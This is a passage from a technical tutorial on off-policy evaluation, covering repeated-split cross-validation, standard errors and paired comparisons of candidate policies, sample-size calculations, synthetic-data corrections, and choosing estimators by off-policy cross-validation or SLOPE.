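Their procedure, Split-Select-Retrain, draws $K$ random half-and-half splits, averages each recipe's scores and retrains the winner on the whole log. The scoring half stays the same size as $K$ grows, whereas more folds in ordinary cross-validation mean fewer rows in each. At the extreme, leave-one-out cross-validation with self-normalized IPS can't distinguish between candidates, because the estimator for a single row is $w_i r_i / w_i = r_i$ for every candidate. In the assistant example, A and B would both score about 0.609, the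 log's average reward.

Nie and colleagues compared the methods on simulated tasks, retraining every chosen recipe on the full log. The table gives the true performance of the resulting policies.

| Task | Two-fold cross-validation | Five-fold cross-validation | Two random halvings | Five random halvings | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment, some patient data hidden, 1,000 patients | 0.74 | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
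| Sepsis treatment, all patient data visible, 200 patients | −10.26 | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Tutoring, 200 students | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Two robot arms moving an object, 200 demonstrations | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hopping robot, mixed-quality log | 2,530 | 2,530 | 3,481 | 3,658 | 3,658 |

Five random half-and-half splits beat five-fold cross-validation on all five tasks, although both methods train each recipe five times. Two such splits did worse than two-fold cross-validation on two tasks, so random splitting is not an advantage in itself. The combination of several splits and a large scoring part seems to help. On the sepsis task with hidden data, which had up to 540 candidate recipes, a single split did worst. Its disadvantage shrank but did not disappear as the log grew from 200 to 5,000 patients.

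Even with repeated splitting, a bad estimator can select a bad policy. With five 50/50 splits on the 1,000-patient task, self-normalized IPS selected a policy that scored 6.75, while ordinary IPS selected one that scored 4.47. Nie and colleagues also tried eight versions of fitted Q evaluation, which predicts future rewards from the recorded state. The policies these selected scored between −75.54 and 2.84. Fitted Q evaluation assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next, but the log omitted the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes.

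Retraining on the full log usually gave better policies than training on half of it. But this leaves no unused rows for estimating the final policy's value, a limitation noted in the paper. Reserving part of the log for testing provides that estimate but leaves less data for training.

### Related rows and changing behavior

All of these splits treat rows as interchangeable, which is wrong when one person contributes many of them. When a user's turns fall on both sides of a split, a reward model can learn that user's habits from the training turns and predict the held-out ones too well. A policy can likewise learn the user's tastes and score highly by satisfying the same user again, which makes its score a poor guide to how it will perform with new users.

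If the system will mostly serve new people, all of a person's rows belong in the same fold. If it will serve the same people again, training on each user's earlier sessions and scoring on the later ones is closer to actual use. Where users are anonymous, the developer can at least keep all rows from a session in the same fold. Grouping rows can leave very few units to split. Ozolcer and Bae's coaching log had only seven.

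*Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) uses folds made of whole sequences for the same reason. When the log is one long sequence, it splits the log into blocks of time and relies on non-adjacent blocks being nearly independent, which requires the influence of past events to fade.

Time also matters when users' behavior drifts. Suppose approval of way 3 falls steadily from 0.72 to 0.60 over the log, still averaging 0.66. Random folds would give B an expected score of 0.652 and A 0.622, as before. By the end of the log, though, B's value is 0.604, below both A's 0.616 and the logging policy's 0.606.

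A time-based split would expose the decline. The developer could train on weeks 1 to 4 and score on week 5, then train on weeks 1 to 5 and score on week 6, and reserve the latest weeks as the test part. If rewards arrive late, the gap between training and scoring should be at least as long as the delay, because a deployed system would not yet have those rewards. But the last tenth of the 2,000-round log has an effective sample size of only about 15 for B, so the developer has to weigh the relevance of recent rows against the noise in their scores.

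Splitting the log in time order also helps if the logging policy was learning as it ran, as the Thompson sampling algorithm at ZOZOTOWN was. Such a policy's later choices depend on earlier rewards, so a reward model fitted on later rows can contain information about the earlier rows it scores. Fitting the model only on rows that came before the ones it scores prevents this.

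## Estimating the error of a score and of the difference between two candidates

An off-policy score is an average over rows, so for a frozen policy the developer can compute the score's standard error from those same rows. The standard error is harder to estimate when cross-validating a training recipe, because each row helps train the policies scored on other rows. The usual formulas therefore give standard errors that are too small.

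### The variance of one score

IPS averages the terms $z_i = w_i r_i$. If the rows are independent, the variance of the score is the variance of one term divided by $n$:

$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\hat V_{\text{IPS}}\big) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}[w^2 r^2] - V(\pi)^2\Big).$$

The developer does not know the expectation, so the plug-in estimate uses the spread of the observed terms instead:

$$\widehat{\text{SE}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(z_i - \hat V\big)^2}.$$

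For the doubly robust estimator, $z_i$ is the whole bracketed term that the estimator averages, with the reward model fitted on other folds. If users contribute several rows each, the developer should first add up the deviations $z_i - \hat V$ within each user, then square each total and add up the squares.

In a log of 2,000 rounds of the invented example where everything happens exactly as often as expected, users approve of 66 of the 100 way-3 answers, and each approved answer adds 16 to candidate B's sum. The 192 approved way-2 answers add 0.67 each, the 960 approved way-1 answers add 0.125 each, and the other 782 rows add nothing. B's average is 0.652 and its per-row variance is 8.07, so its standard error is 0.064, about twice the true gap between A and B. The 66 approved way-3 answers make up 99% of the sum of squares. Candidate A's terms are all 2.67 or less, its per-row variance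 is 0.62, and its standard error is 0.018.

For a reward of 0 or 1, the per-row variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(w r) = \mathbb{E}\big[w^2 q(1-q)\big] + \operatorname{Var}(w q).$$

For B the two parts are 2.89 and 5.18. The first comes from uncertainty about whether users approve. The second comes from chance variation in how often way 3 turns up, which is about 100 times in 2,000 rounds, give or take 10. Each extra appearance raises B's score by about 0.005, although the number of appearances has nothing to do with how good B is.

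A doubly robust estimator with a perfect reward model removes the second part, which lowers B's per-row variance to 2.89 and its standard error to 0.038. The crude model that predicts 0.60 for everything lowers the variance almost as much, to 2.93. It subtracts 0.60 from every reward, so an extra way-3 row adds only 1.56 to B's sum on average, instead of 10.56.

A constant used like this is called a baseline. In *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, Gupta (2025) treats IPS, self-normalized IPS and the doubly robust estimator as versions of one baseline-corrected estimator and derives the baseline with the lowest variance. If the estimator averages $c + w_i(r_i - c)$, the constant that minimizes variance is $\operatorname{Cov}(wr, w)/\operatorname{Var}(w)$. For B this is 0.66, and the variance is again 2.89. A constant does this well because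 the three approval rates are close. If approval varied a lot between contexts and actions, a fitted model would do better, but even a perfect model would not remove the variance that arises because the candidate's value differs between contexts.

### Comparing two candidates on the same rows

To compare A and B, the developer should subtract the two terms in each row and compute the standard error of the differences:

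$$d_i = z_i^{B} - z_i^{A} = \big(w_i^{B} - w_i^{A}\big)\, r_i .$$

The second equality holds for IPS. An approved answer gives $-0.5$ in way 1, $-2$ in way 2 and $14$ in way 3. The differences average 0.030 and have a variance of 6.97, so the standard error at 2,000 rounds is 0.059. Combining the two separate standard errors as if they came from different logs would give 0.066.

Pairing helps only a little here because A and B behave so differently, but it helps much more with similar candidates. Suppose a variant of A uses way 1 with probability 0.48 and way 2 with probability 0.42, for a true gain of 0.0008. The standard error of the difference is 0.025 unpaired and 0.001 paired. Two candidates' intervals can therefore overlap almost completely even when the log contains good evidence that one is better.

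### How many rounds a comparison needs

Suppose the developer will prefer B only if a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that B is no better than A. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$, the log needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

rounds, where $\sigma_d^2$ is the per-row variance of the paired difference.

| Estimator | Variance of $d$ | Standard error, 2,000 rounds | Standard error, 20,000 rounds | Rounds for 80% power |
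|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 6.97 | 0.059 | 0.019 | about 48,000 |
| Doubly robust, 0.60 for everything | 2.42 | 0.035 | 0.011 | about 16,600 |
| Doubly robust, perfect model | 2.39 | 0.035 | 0.011 | about 16,400 |

With 2,000 rounds and IPS, the test has a 13% chance of detecting B's advantage, and B gets the lower score in about 31% of logs. With 20,000 rounds, these figures are 48% and 5%. Switching to the crude reward model helps almost as much as tripling the number of rounds.

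It is often more urgent to know whether a candidate beats the system already running. With IPS, it would take about 26,000 rounds to show that B does, but only about 13,400 to show that A does. A needs fewer rounds, even though its gain of 0.013 is less than a third of B's, because it stays much closer to the logging policy.

The developer can do a rough version of this calculation before looking at any rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\sigma_d^2$ cannot exceed the mean of $(w^B - w^A)^2$. That mean is 10.6 in the example, so the required sample is at most about 73,000 rounds. $\Delta$ is best set to the smallest improvement worth acting on. The difference observed in the log is a poor substitute because chance can inflate it, which makes the required sample look too small. These figures assume one comparison chosen in advance, and picking the best of many candidates takes more data.

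### Why the spread across folds is misleading

Many people estimate the error of a cross-validated score from how much the $K$ fold scores differ. This is valid for a frozen policy scored with IPS, because the folds share no rows and their scores are therefore independent, but it uses only $K$ numbers when thousands are available. When a recipe trains a new policy for each fold, the scores are no longer independent, because a row that helps to score one policy also helps to train all the others. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) adds that in small samples the training sets can also contain different mixes of hidden groups, so the learning problem itself may differ between folds.

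Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out the consequences. With $n$ rows in folds of $m$ rows each, the variance of the cross-validated average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one row's score, $\omega$ is the covariance between two rows in the same fold, which share a trained model, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between two rows in different folds. The usual estimate from the spread of fold scores is biased, as *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) also explains. The bias is exactly $-\gamma$, because the spread does not reflect anything that raises or lowers all the fold scores together.

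No clever formula gets around this. Let $\mu$ be the expected score. An estimator built from products of row scores has an expected value of the form

$$a(\sigma^2+\mu^2) + b(\omega+\mu^2) + c(\gamma+\mu^2).$$

$a$, $b$ and $c$ must equal $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$ to match the true variance. These values add up to 1, but $\mu^2$ cancels only if they add up to 0. Bengio and Grandvalet also rule out estimators of other forms, so no estimator based on one cross-validation run is unbiased for every distribution. Rerunning cross-validation with new folds does not help, because the rows are still the same.

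The bias can be large. In their simulations of linear regression with 30 features, $\gamma$ contributed a lot to the variance in small samples but little in large ones. When they added outliers, it contributed about as much as $\sigma^2$ even with 20 rows per feature. This is worrying for logs, because a few rows with large weights can influence training in a similar way.

Bates and colleagues give an example with 90 rows and 1,000 features. They estimated the variance from the spread of individual row errors instead of fold scores, and the estimate was still too small by a factor of 2.65. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

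Their remedy, nested cross-validation, gets the missing information from extra model fits. The analyst sets one fold aside, runs a complete cross-validation on the remaining rows, then trains a model on all of those rows and scores it on the fold set aside. The squared difference between the two results reflects the error of cross-validation plus the sampling noise in the fold set aside. That noise is easy to estimate because the model was not trained on that fold. Subtracting it and averaging over folds and many random partitions gives an estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation. The resulting intervals had approximately correct coverage in many examples where the usual ones failed. With ten folds, though, each partition takes dozens of fits, which is practical for a small decision head but usually not for a language model.

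### More random splits do not replace more data

Scores from repeated random splits also share rows. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, start from a result by Nadeau and Bengio for the average of $K$ random splits:

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{1}{K}\sigma_1^2 + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau .$$

The first term contains $\sigma_1^2$, the variance of a single split's score, and vanishes as $K$ grows. The second contains $\tau$, the covariance between the scores of two splits, and does not. Nadeau and Bengio suggested approximating $\tau$ by $\sigma_1^2$ times the fraction of rows used for scoring. The approximation leads to the corrected resampled t-test, which divides the average difference between two recipes by

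$$\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{n_{\text{score}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\Big)\, s^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the $K$ differences. The uncorrected test has only the $1/K$.

The approximation is exact for a frozen policy scored with IPS, as in the example. The table gives the standard error of B's score when the developer repeatedly scores B on a random half of the 2,000 rounds.

| Random halves | True standard error | Uncorrected estimate |
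|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.090 | none |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.028 |
| 50 | 0.064 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.064 | 0.003 |

As the number of splits grows, the true error levels off at the value for scoring every row once, but the uncorrected estimate keeps shrinking. A developer could therefore make any difference look significant by running enough splits. The corrected formula would give the true error on average in each row with at least two halves.

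O'Connell and Speiser (2026) prove a general version of this separation in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*. Schemes that train on the same fraction of the data have the same sampling variance and differ only in split noise, which arises because some rows are scored or trained on more often than others. $K$-fold cross-validation uses every row equally, so to a first approximation it has no split noise, whereas independent random splits do. A developer who wants the large scoring halves that worked well for Nie and colleagues can therefore train on each half in turn before drawing a new division. Cief and colleagues find the same two sources of error when they compare estimators. One term in their error bound falls as the number of splits grows, and another depends only on the size of the log.

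Repeated splitting is still worth doing for recipes. Under the approximation, scoring on 20% of the rows and repeating indefinitely is equivalent to having about five times as much scoring data. In simulations with 200 splits, Eve and colleagues measured a factor of 4.8 for ridge regression, 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that draws random features at each fit. Unstable methods gain more because models from different splits make different mistakes on the same row, and averaging cancels some of them. These factors leave out one source of variance because each model was compared with its own true error. More splits also made rankings more reliable. However, significance tests within a single run detected real differences far less often than the rankings put the candidates in the right order, and adding splits did not change that.

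### Recipes that are nearly alike

Later theory shows when simple intervals are valid for cross-validation. The main condition is stability, which means roughly that replacing one training row barely changes the score on a new row. With enough stability, the standardized score approaches a normal distribution. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) distinguishes two quantities to estimate, the average performance of the $K$ models actually trained and the expected performance over all training sets of that size. The first is usually easier to cover with an interval, but it describes models that the developer will discard. *Model Class Selection* (2025) uses a weak form of stability to get a normal limit for the difference between two recipes.

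Stability of each recipe is not enough, however, as Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) prove in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*. Let $h$ be the difference between two recipes' losses on a new row. Their condition is that

$$\frac{n\,\gamma(h)}{\sigma^2(h)} \to 0,$$

where $\gamma(h)$, unrelated to the covariance above, measures how much $h$ changes when one training row is replaced, apart from shifts in its average. The denominator $\sigma^2(h)$ is the variance of $h$ across new rows after averaging over training sets. As two recipes become alike, the denominator shrinks towards zero, and an instability that was harmless for either recipe alone can dominate.

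This happens with the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. Bayle and colleagues compared two versions with slightly different penalties, using ten features of which six were irrelevant. The intervals for each version were accurate, but the intervals for the difference were much too narrow. Adding data, up to 100,000 rows, did not help because the ratio above grows like $\sqrt{n}$. In the same test, the intervals for the difference were accurate for ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. These results are for linear models with well-behaved data, and there is no reason to assume that policy training, with its large weights and discrete choices, does better.

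They also offer a safe alternative, which is to compute a 97.5% interval for each recipe, $[L_1, U_1]$ and $[L_2, U_2]$, and use $[L_1 - U_2,\; U_1 - L_2]$ as a 95% interval for the difference. This requires only that each interval be valid on its own, but it loses the benefit of pairing. For candidate A and its close variant at 2,000 rounds, the interval would be about ±0.080 instead of ±0.002. Frozen policies are not retrained, so the instability does not arise and the paired interval is fine. This is another reason to make the release decision on a test part with one frozen policy per recipe.

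### Intervals when a few weights are large

The normal interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes the average is close to normally distributed, which requires more rows when a few of them dominate. Replacing 1.96 with a value from the t distribution makes no visible difference at 2,000 rows, although B's score depends mostly on about 100 of them.

A candidate whose score is too low by chance also gets an interval that is too narrow, because the score and its estimated error rise and fall together. If users approved of 52 way-3 answers instead of 66, B would score 0.540 with a standard error of 0.057, and the 95% interval would end at 0.651, just below the true value of 0.652. If they approved of 80, B would score 0.764, which is equally far from the true value, but the standard error would be 0.070 and the interval would include the true value.

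The bootstrap draws $n$ rows from the log with replacement, recomputes the score, repeats this many times and takes percentiles of the results. It can produce lopsided intervals, and it works for self-normalized or clipped scores without a new formula. To compare two candidates, the developer computes both scores on each resample. If users contribute several rows, the developer resamples users. (Systems whose early actions affect later inputs have other versions, such as the model-based bootstrap.)

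Empirical Bernstein bounds hold for any sample size and any distribution with a known range. If every term lies between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true value is no lower than

$$\hat V - \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7 M \ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $s^2$ is the sample variance of the terms. For IPS with rewards between 0 and 1, $M$ is the largest possible weight. The table gives 95% lower bounds for logs in which the score and variance happen to equal their true values.

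| | Normal | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| A, 2,000 rounds | 0.593 | 0.563 |
| B, 2,000 rounds | 0.548 | 0.411 |
| A, 20,000 rounds | 0.613 | 0.606 |
| B, 20,000 rounds | 0.619 | 0.591 |

The guaranteed bound is much looser for B than for A. Bounds that shrink the large weights, such as those based on logarithmic smoothing, are tighter and become important when choosing among many candidates.

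All of these methods estimate the variance from the log, so they can greatly underestimate it if the log is missing the rare rows that cause most of it. In the earlier example, the candidate takes a rare action with a weight of 1,000 with probability 0.10, and 82% of 2,000-round logs do not contain that action. If users approve of every action 60% of the time and the candidate otherwise behaves like the logging policy, its true value is 0.60 and the true standard error of its score at 2,000 rounds is 0.17. But in the logs without the action, the candidate scores about 0.54 with an estimated standard error of 0.010, so the normal interval is too narrow and misses the true value. The bootstrap can't correct this because it only resamples rows that the log contains.

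The Bernstein bound is still valid if $M$ is 1,000, but its last term is then 4.3, which puts the lower bound far below zero. That is useless for an approval rate, which can't be negative. Setting $M$ to the largest weight seen in the log, about 0.9, would make the bound look informative, but it would no longer be guaranteed to hold. If the bound is useless with the correct $M$, the log is not enough to answer the question.

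Clipping the weights limits the variance but biases the score. A common cap is $\sqrt{n}$, or about 45 at 2,000 rounds. This cap doesn't affect B's weights, but it would cut the rare action's weight by more than 95%, so the score would be too low by about 0.057 on average. An interval around a clipped score doesn't account for this bias unless the developer adds it.

### Adding synthetic data

Adding simulated data to a log with too few relevant rows can produce short intervals that miss the true value, because a large synthetic sample shrinks the standard error without reducing the simulator's bias. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows this for sequences of decisions in four settings: inventory control, sepsis treatment, a simulated running robot and hospital records. Pooling real and synthetic sequences and applying ordinary importance sampling gave very short intervals that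 missed the true value in all four. For sepsis, where the true value was −0.56, the interval was 0.008 long.

Their method for a policy's average value, DR-PPI, uses real data to correct the simulator. Using cross-fitting with two halves of the log, it fits a generative model on one half and simulates the candidate with it. It then adds the average gap, on the other half, between the reweighted real rewards and the simulated rewards from the same starting points. The estimated variance is

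$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\hat\sigma_{f_1}^2}{N} + \frac{\hat\sigma_{b_1}^2}{n/2} + \frac{\hat\sigma_{f_2}^2}{N} + \frac{\hat\sigma_{b_2}^2}{n/2}\right),$$

where $\hat\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the simulated rewards, $\hat\sigma_b^2$ the variance of the gaps, and $N$ the number of simulated sequences per half. More simulation shrinks only the terms with $N$. The others depend on real rows and their weights.

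In repeated trials, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time. With 25 or 50 trials per setting, these figures are uncertain by several percentage points. In the inventory task, where each of 11 actions had a true propensity of 0.091, errors of 0.02 in most of the recorded propensities reduced coverage from 96% to 82%.

The gain in precision was modest. This table compares the lengths of single intervals, all of which contained the true value.

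| Setting | Importance sampling, normal | Importance sampling, bootstrap | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 1,930 | 1,982 | 1,918 |
| Sepsis | 1.58 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| Running robot | 281.9 | 271.7 | 281.8 |
| Hospital records | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.19 |

Only the sepsis interval is clearly shorter, and its length is still twice the value it estimates. Mandyam and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in the other cases to deterministic environments and poor simulators. The correction's form also limits the gain, because subtracting an unweighted simulated reward from a weighted real one removes only the variation that the starting point explains. In the assistant example, where all contexts are alike, even a perfect simulator would leave B's standard error at 0.064 with ordinary importance weights. The doubly robust estimator, which weights the residuals, reduces it to 0.038 with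 the same information.

A second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for one starting state by calibrating the gaps between real and simulated outcomes. Its coverage was between 92% and 98%.

Mandyam and colleagues suggest computing both the bootstrap interval and the DR-PPI interval and using the narrower one, but they leave a rigorous rule to future work. This is risky when the weights are heavy-tailed, since the narrower interval may be narrow only because the rows with the largest weights are missing from the log.

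## Choosing the estimator by off-policy cross-validation

An interval describes the noise in one estimator's score, but the developer still has to choose an estimator. Developers can't rely on published comparisons for this, because the best estimator changes with the log. *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation* compared seven estimators on the ZOZOTOWN data by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. With 30,000 rows, the direct method had the lowest error, although the others were within 4% of it. With 300,000 rows, it had the highest error, almost 11 times that of IPS with clipped weights, which had the lowest. This is probably because the direct method's bias did not shrink as the log grew. Yet clipped IPS ranked last on a coupon platform with about 40,000 users, where some logging policies were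 nearly deterministic.

### Standing in for the unknown value

Held-out data do not contain the candidate policy's true value, so estimates cannot be checked against it. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy, 2020) argues that cross-validation therefore fails. Measuring an estimator's error is itself an off-policy evaluation problem, and no method for it is both unbiased and low in variance.

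Cief and colleagues reply that held-out labels in supervised learning are noisy too, and that cross-validation still works because it averages over many of them. They replace the policy's unknown value with an unbiased estimate, which they call the validator, computed from held-out rows. The analogy is imperfect because a supervised test set gives one comparison per example, whereas each split of a log gives only one comparison in total, and every split reuses the same rows.

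Their procedure works as follows for one candidate policy:

1. Choose an unbiased validator, such as IPS or the doubly robust estimator.
2. Estimate the per-row variance of the validator, $\sigma_v^2$, and of each estimator under evaluation, $\sigma_e^2$.
3. For each estimator, split the log at random $K$ times into $n_e$ rows for the estimator and $n_v$ for the validator, with $n_e/n_v = \sigma_e^2/\sigma_v^2$.
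4. In each split, compute both estimates of the candidate's value and square the difference.
5. Average the $K$ squares, add a penalty for their spread, and choose the estimator with the lowest total.
6. Apply that estimator to the whole log.

For candidate B in the invented example, an IPS validator has a per-row variance of 8.07, and a doubly robust estimator with a perfect reward model has 2.89. The estimator therefore gets $2.89/(2.89+8.07)$, or about 26% of the rows. In a log of 2,000 rounds, about 530 rows go to the estimator and the other 1,470 to the validator. If one split gives a doubly robust estimate of 0.67 and an IPS estimate of 0.61, its loss is $0.06^2 = 0.0036$.

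### What the average loss measures

Let $b$ be the bias of the estimator under evaluation. The two parts of a split share no rows, so their errors are independent, and the expected loss over all possible logs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V_e - \hat V_v)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_e} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{n_v}.$$

Under the ratio in step 3, each of the last two terms equals $(\sigma_e^2+\sigma_v^2)/n$, which gives

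$$b^2 + \frac{2(\sigma_e^2+\sigma_v^2)}{n}.$$

The developer wants to rank the estimators by $b^2 + \sigma_e^2/n$, their mean squared error on the whole log. The validator's variance adds the same amount to every estimator's loss, so on average it does not change the ranking. But the estimator's own variance counts twice, which favours estimators with low variance and some bias. This effect matters most when the log is small.

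Cief and colleagues propose the ratio as a way to minimize the two noise terms, but it only makes them equal, and their sum is the same as with an even split. Splitting the rows in proportion to the standard deviations minimizes the sum. For B, this would give the estimator 37% of the rows and reduce the noise by about 6%. The loss from using the proposed ratio is therefore small compared with that from the 90/10 split of ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, which would make the noise almost four times as large because the validator gets so few rows.

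An estimator with almost no variance causes a bigger problem. The direct method with the crude model, which predicts 0.60 for everything, gives the same estimate whichever rows it uses. The rule then assigns almost the whole log to the validator, and the expected loss falls to $b^2 + \sigma_v^2/n$. The table shows the result for B with 2,000 rounds, before any penalty.

| Estimator of B's value | True mean squared error | Expected loss |
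|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.0040 | 0.0161 |
| Direct method, 0.60 for everything | 0.0027 | 0.0067 |
| Doubly robust, perfect model | 0.0014 | 0.0110 |

The crude model has the lowest expected loss, even though its true error is nearly twice that of the doubly robust estimator. The doubly robust estimator becomes more accurate than the crude model at about 1,070 rounds, but its expected loss doesn't become lower until about 5,100. Using the same even split for all three estimators would almost remove this ranking error, with expected losses of 0.0108 for the crude model and 0.0110 for the doubly robust estimator.

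A related problem arises with fitted reward models, because the variance estimate in step 2 measures how much the predictions differ between contexts, not how much the model would change if the developer refitted it on other data. If the predictions are nearly the same in every context, the rule leaves very few rows for fitting. Reserving a minimum share of the log for the estimator, say a quarter, would prevent this.

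### Errors that every split shares

In the earlier log where users approve of 80 way-3 answers instead of 66, IPS and the doubly robust estimator both give B a score of 0.764 because they rely on the same 80 approvals. The validator's estimates also average 0.764 over many splits, so the doubly robust estimator appears unbiased, although its score is 0.112 too high. The crude model's 0.60 appears to be off by 0.164 but is only 0.052 from the true value. Using more splits makes this comparison more precise but does not correct it.

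Cief and colleagues prove that the variance of the average loss is of order $1/K$, but they treat the log as fixed and only the split as random. As $K$ grows, the average therefore converges to a value that depends on the particular log. Their bound on the true squared error is twice the expected loss plus four other terms, each multiplied by 4, so the estimator with the lowest loss need not be the most accurate.

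The paper describes the penalty in step 5 as one standard error, after a rule from supervised learning, but the printed algorithm adds the standard deviation of the $K$ losses. Dividing by $\sqrt{K}$ to get a standard error would make the penalty about a third as large with ten splits, and would understate the uncertainty because the splits overlap. The printed penalty doesn't shrink as $K$ grows. If the disagreements were normally distributed around zero, their squares would have a standard deviation 1.4 times the mean of the squares, so the penalty would more than double the score. The penalty is better understood as a way to favor estimators that consistently agree with the validator than as a confidence bound.

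### How well it worked

The experiments use nine public classification datasets from the UCI repository. Each example's features are the context, the guessed class is the action, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess. Because the labels determine the reward of every action, the true value of any policy is known. The logs have between 107 and 10,000 rows.

In the main test, each method chose among IPS, the direct method and the doubly robust estimator, with ten splits and results averaged over 500 runs. Cross-validation with a doubly robust validator was significantly better than every alternative on two datasets and never much worse on the others. To check whether it did well only because it favored the estimator it used as validator, which happened to be the best, Cief and colleagues changed the candidate policy to one that prefers the actions the logging policy avoids. The doubly robust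 estimator was no longer the best, but cross-validation with it as validator still chose well.

They then tuned settings such as the weight cap for seven other estimators, across 90 combinations of dataset, logging policy and candidate. Where theory-based values existed, they were generally the best. Cross-validation often matched them and needed no theory specific to the estimator.

The ablations start from 90/10 splits with no penalty and add one component at a time. Adding the penalty alone helped a lot, and switching to the variance-based split alone helped even more. With that split in place, the penalty made no further difference, and increasing $K$ from 10 to 100 helped only marginally. This fits the calculation above, since both versions of the split greatly increase the validator's share.

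On a laptop, off-policy cross-validation with a doubly robust validator took 0.13 seconds to evaluate one policy, compared with 13.91 seconds for PAS-IF, a rival method that trains a neural network for each choice.

These tests were fairly easy for the validator. They had at most 26 actions, and the logging policies gave each action some probability. The rewards also had no noise once the action was fixed, whereas user approval is much less predictable.

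### When the validator is biased or too noisy

With the direct method as the validator, cross-validation kept choosing the direct method even where it performed poorly. An estimator that shares the validator's bias produces similar values and so appears accurate. The same algebra applies to ranking reward models. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, a 2026 benchmark, used the direct method and IPS to pick policies and found that their ranking similarly depended on how the policies were judged. The direct method picked better policies where the exact values were known, but IPS did better where the policies were judged by an inverse-propensity estimate.

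An unbiased validator can fail too if overlap is poor. Betlei (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders*, tested this on a recommender that represents each item by a short sequence of codes. Items whose codes begin the same way form a cluster, and the weights are much more even when computed for clusters instead of items. The developer must choose how many opening codes the items in a cluster share, since large clusters add bias and small ones add variance.

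In a simulation with 7,339 items and 5,000 logged rows, the only unbiased validator was IPS on individual items. Its typical error was 1.57, more than three times the true value of 0.499. Choosing the number of codes by cross-validation led to an error of 0.133, compared with 0.096 for a rule that uses only variances. A self-normalized validator worked better, but it is slightly biased and did no better than SLOPE, the method proposed by Su and colleagues. The old objection is therefore right for logs like this one. A developer can check beforehand by computing the validator's standard error. If it is larger than the plausible differences between the estimators, cross-validation gives little information for choosing between them.

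### Comparing intervals with SLOPE

SLOPE avoids measuring errors. The developer arranges the estimators from the least biased and noisiest to the most biased and least noisy, for example by lowering the cap on the weights step by step. If $c_i$ bounds the random error of estimator $i$ with high probability, its interval is

$$I_i = \big[\hat V_i - 2c_i,\; \hat V_i + 2c_i\big].$$

The developer starts with the noisiest estimator and moves along the list as long as all the intervals so far share at least one value, then chooses the last estimator for which they do. Noise alone could explain why the estimates up to that one differ, but if the next interval leaves no shared value, some of the difference must be bias.

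The method needs the bias never to decrease along the list, and $c_i$ never to increase or to fall by more than a factor $\kappa$ from one estimator to the next. Under these conditions, Su and colleagues prove that the chosen estimator's error is at most

$$6\,(1+1/\kappa)\,\min_i\,(b_i + c_i),$$

where $b_i$ is a bound on the bias that the developer doesn't need to know. The guarantee is about how the error scales, and it can be far too loose to help with one particular log. The table applies SLOPE to the weight cap for candidate B, in a 2,000-round log where everything happens as often as expected.

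| Weight cap | Score | Standard error | Score ± 4 standard errors | Score ± 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.652 | 0.064 | 0.398 to 0.906 | 0.525 to 0.779 |
| 8 | 0.388 | 0.032 | 0.261 to 0.515 | 0.325 to 0.451 |
| 4 | 0.256 | 0.016 | 0.192 to 0.320 | 0.224 to 0.288 |

In their experiments, Su and colleagues set $c_i$ to two standard errors, so the intervals extend four standard errors each way. The first two intervals then overlap, and SLOPE chooses a cap of 8, which makes B's score too low by 0.264. The guarantee allows an error of up to 2.3, which is too large to be useful for an approval rate. In their version, Cief and colleagues used intervals that extend two standard errors each way. At that width the first two intervals don't overlap, so SLOPE would correctly leave the weights uncapped.

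SLOPE is most useful for tuning a single estimator with one setting that trades bias for variance. It took 0.005 seconds per evaluation in the UCI tests, and it needs no unbiased validator. In Betlei's simulation, it achieved 67% to 81% of the improvement available from the best cluster size. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) uses a later version, which relaxes the ordering condition slightly, to choose which action features to include in the weights.

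SLOPE is less suitable for choosing between different types of estimator, because the types may have no natural order. IPS and the doubly robust estimator are both unbiased, so their intervals usually overlap. In the UCI test with the reversed candidate, SLOPE mostly chose the doubly robust estimator regardless of how well it performed.

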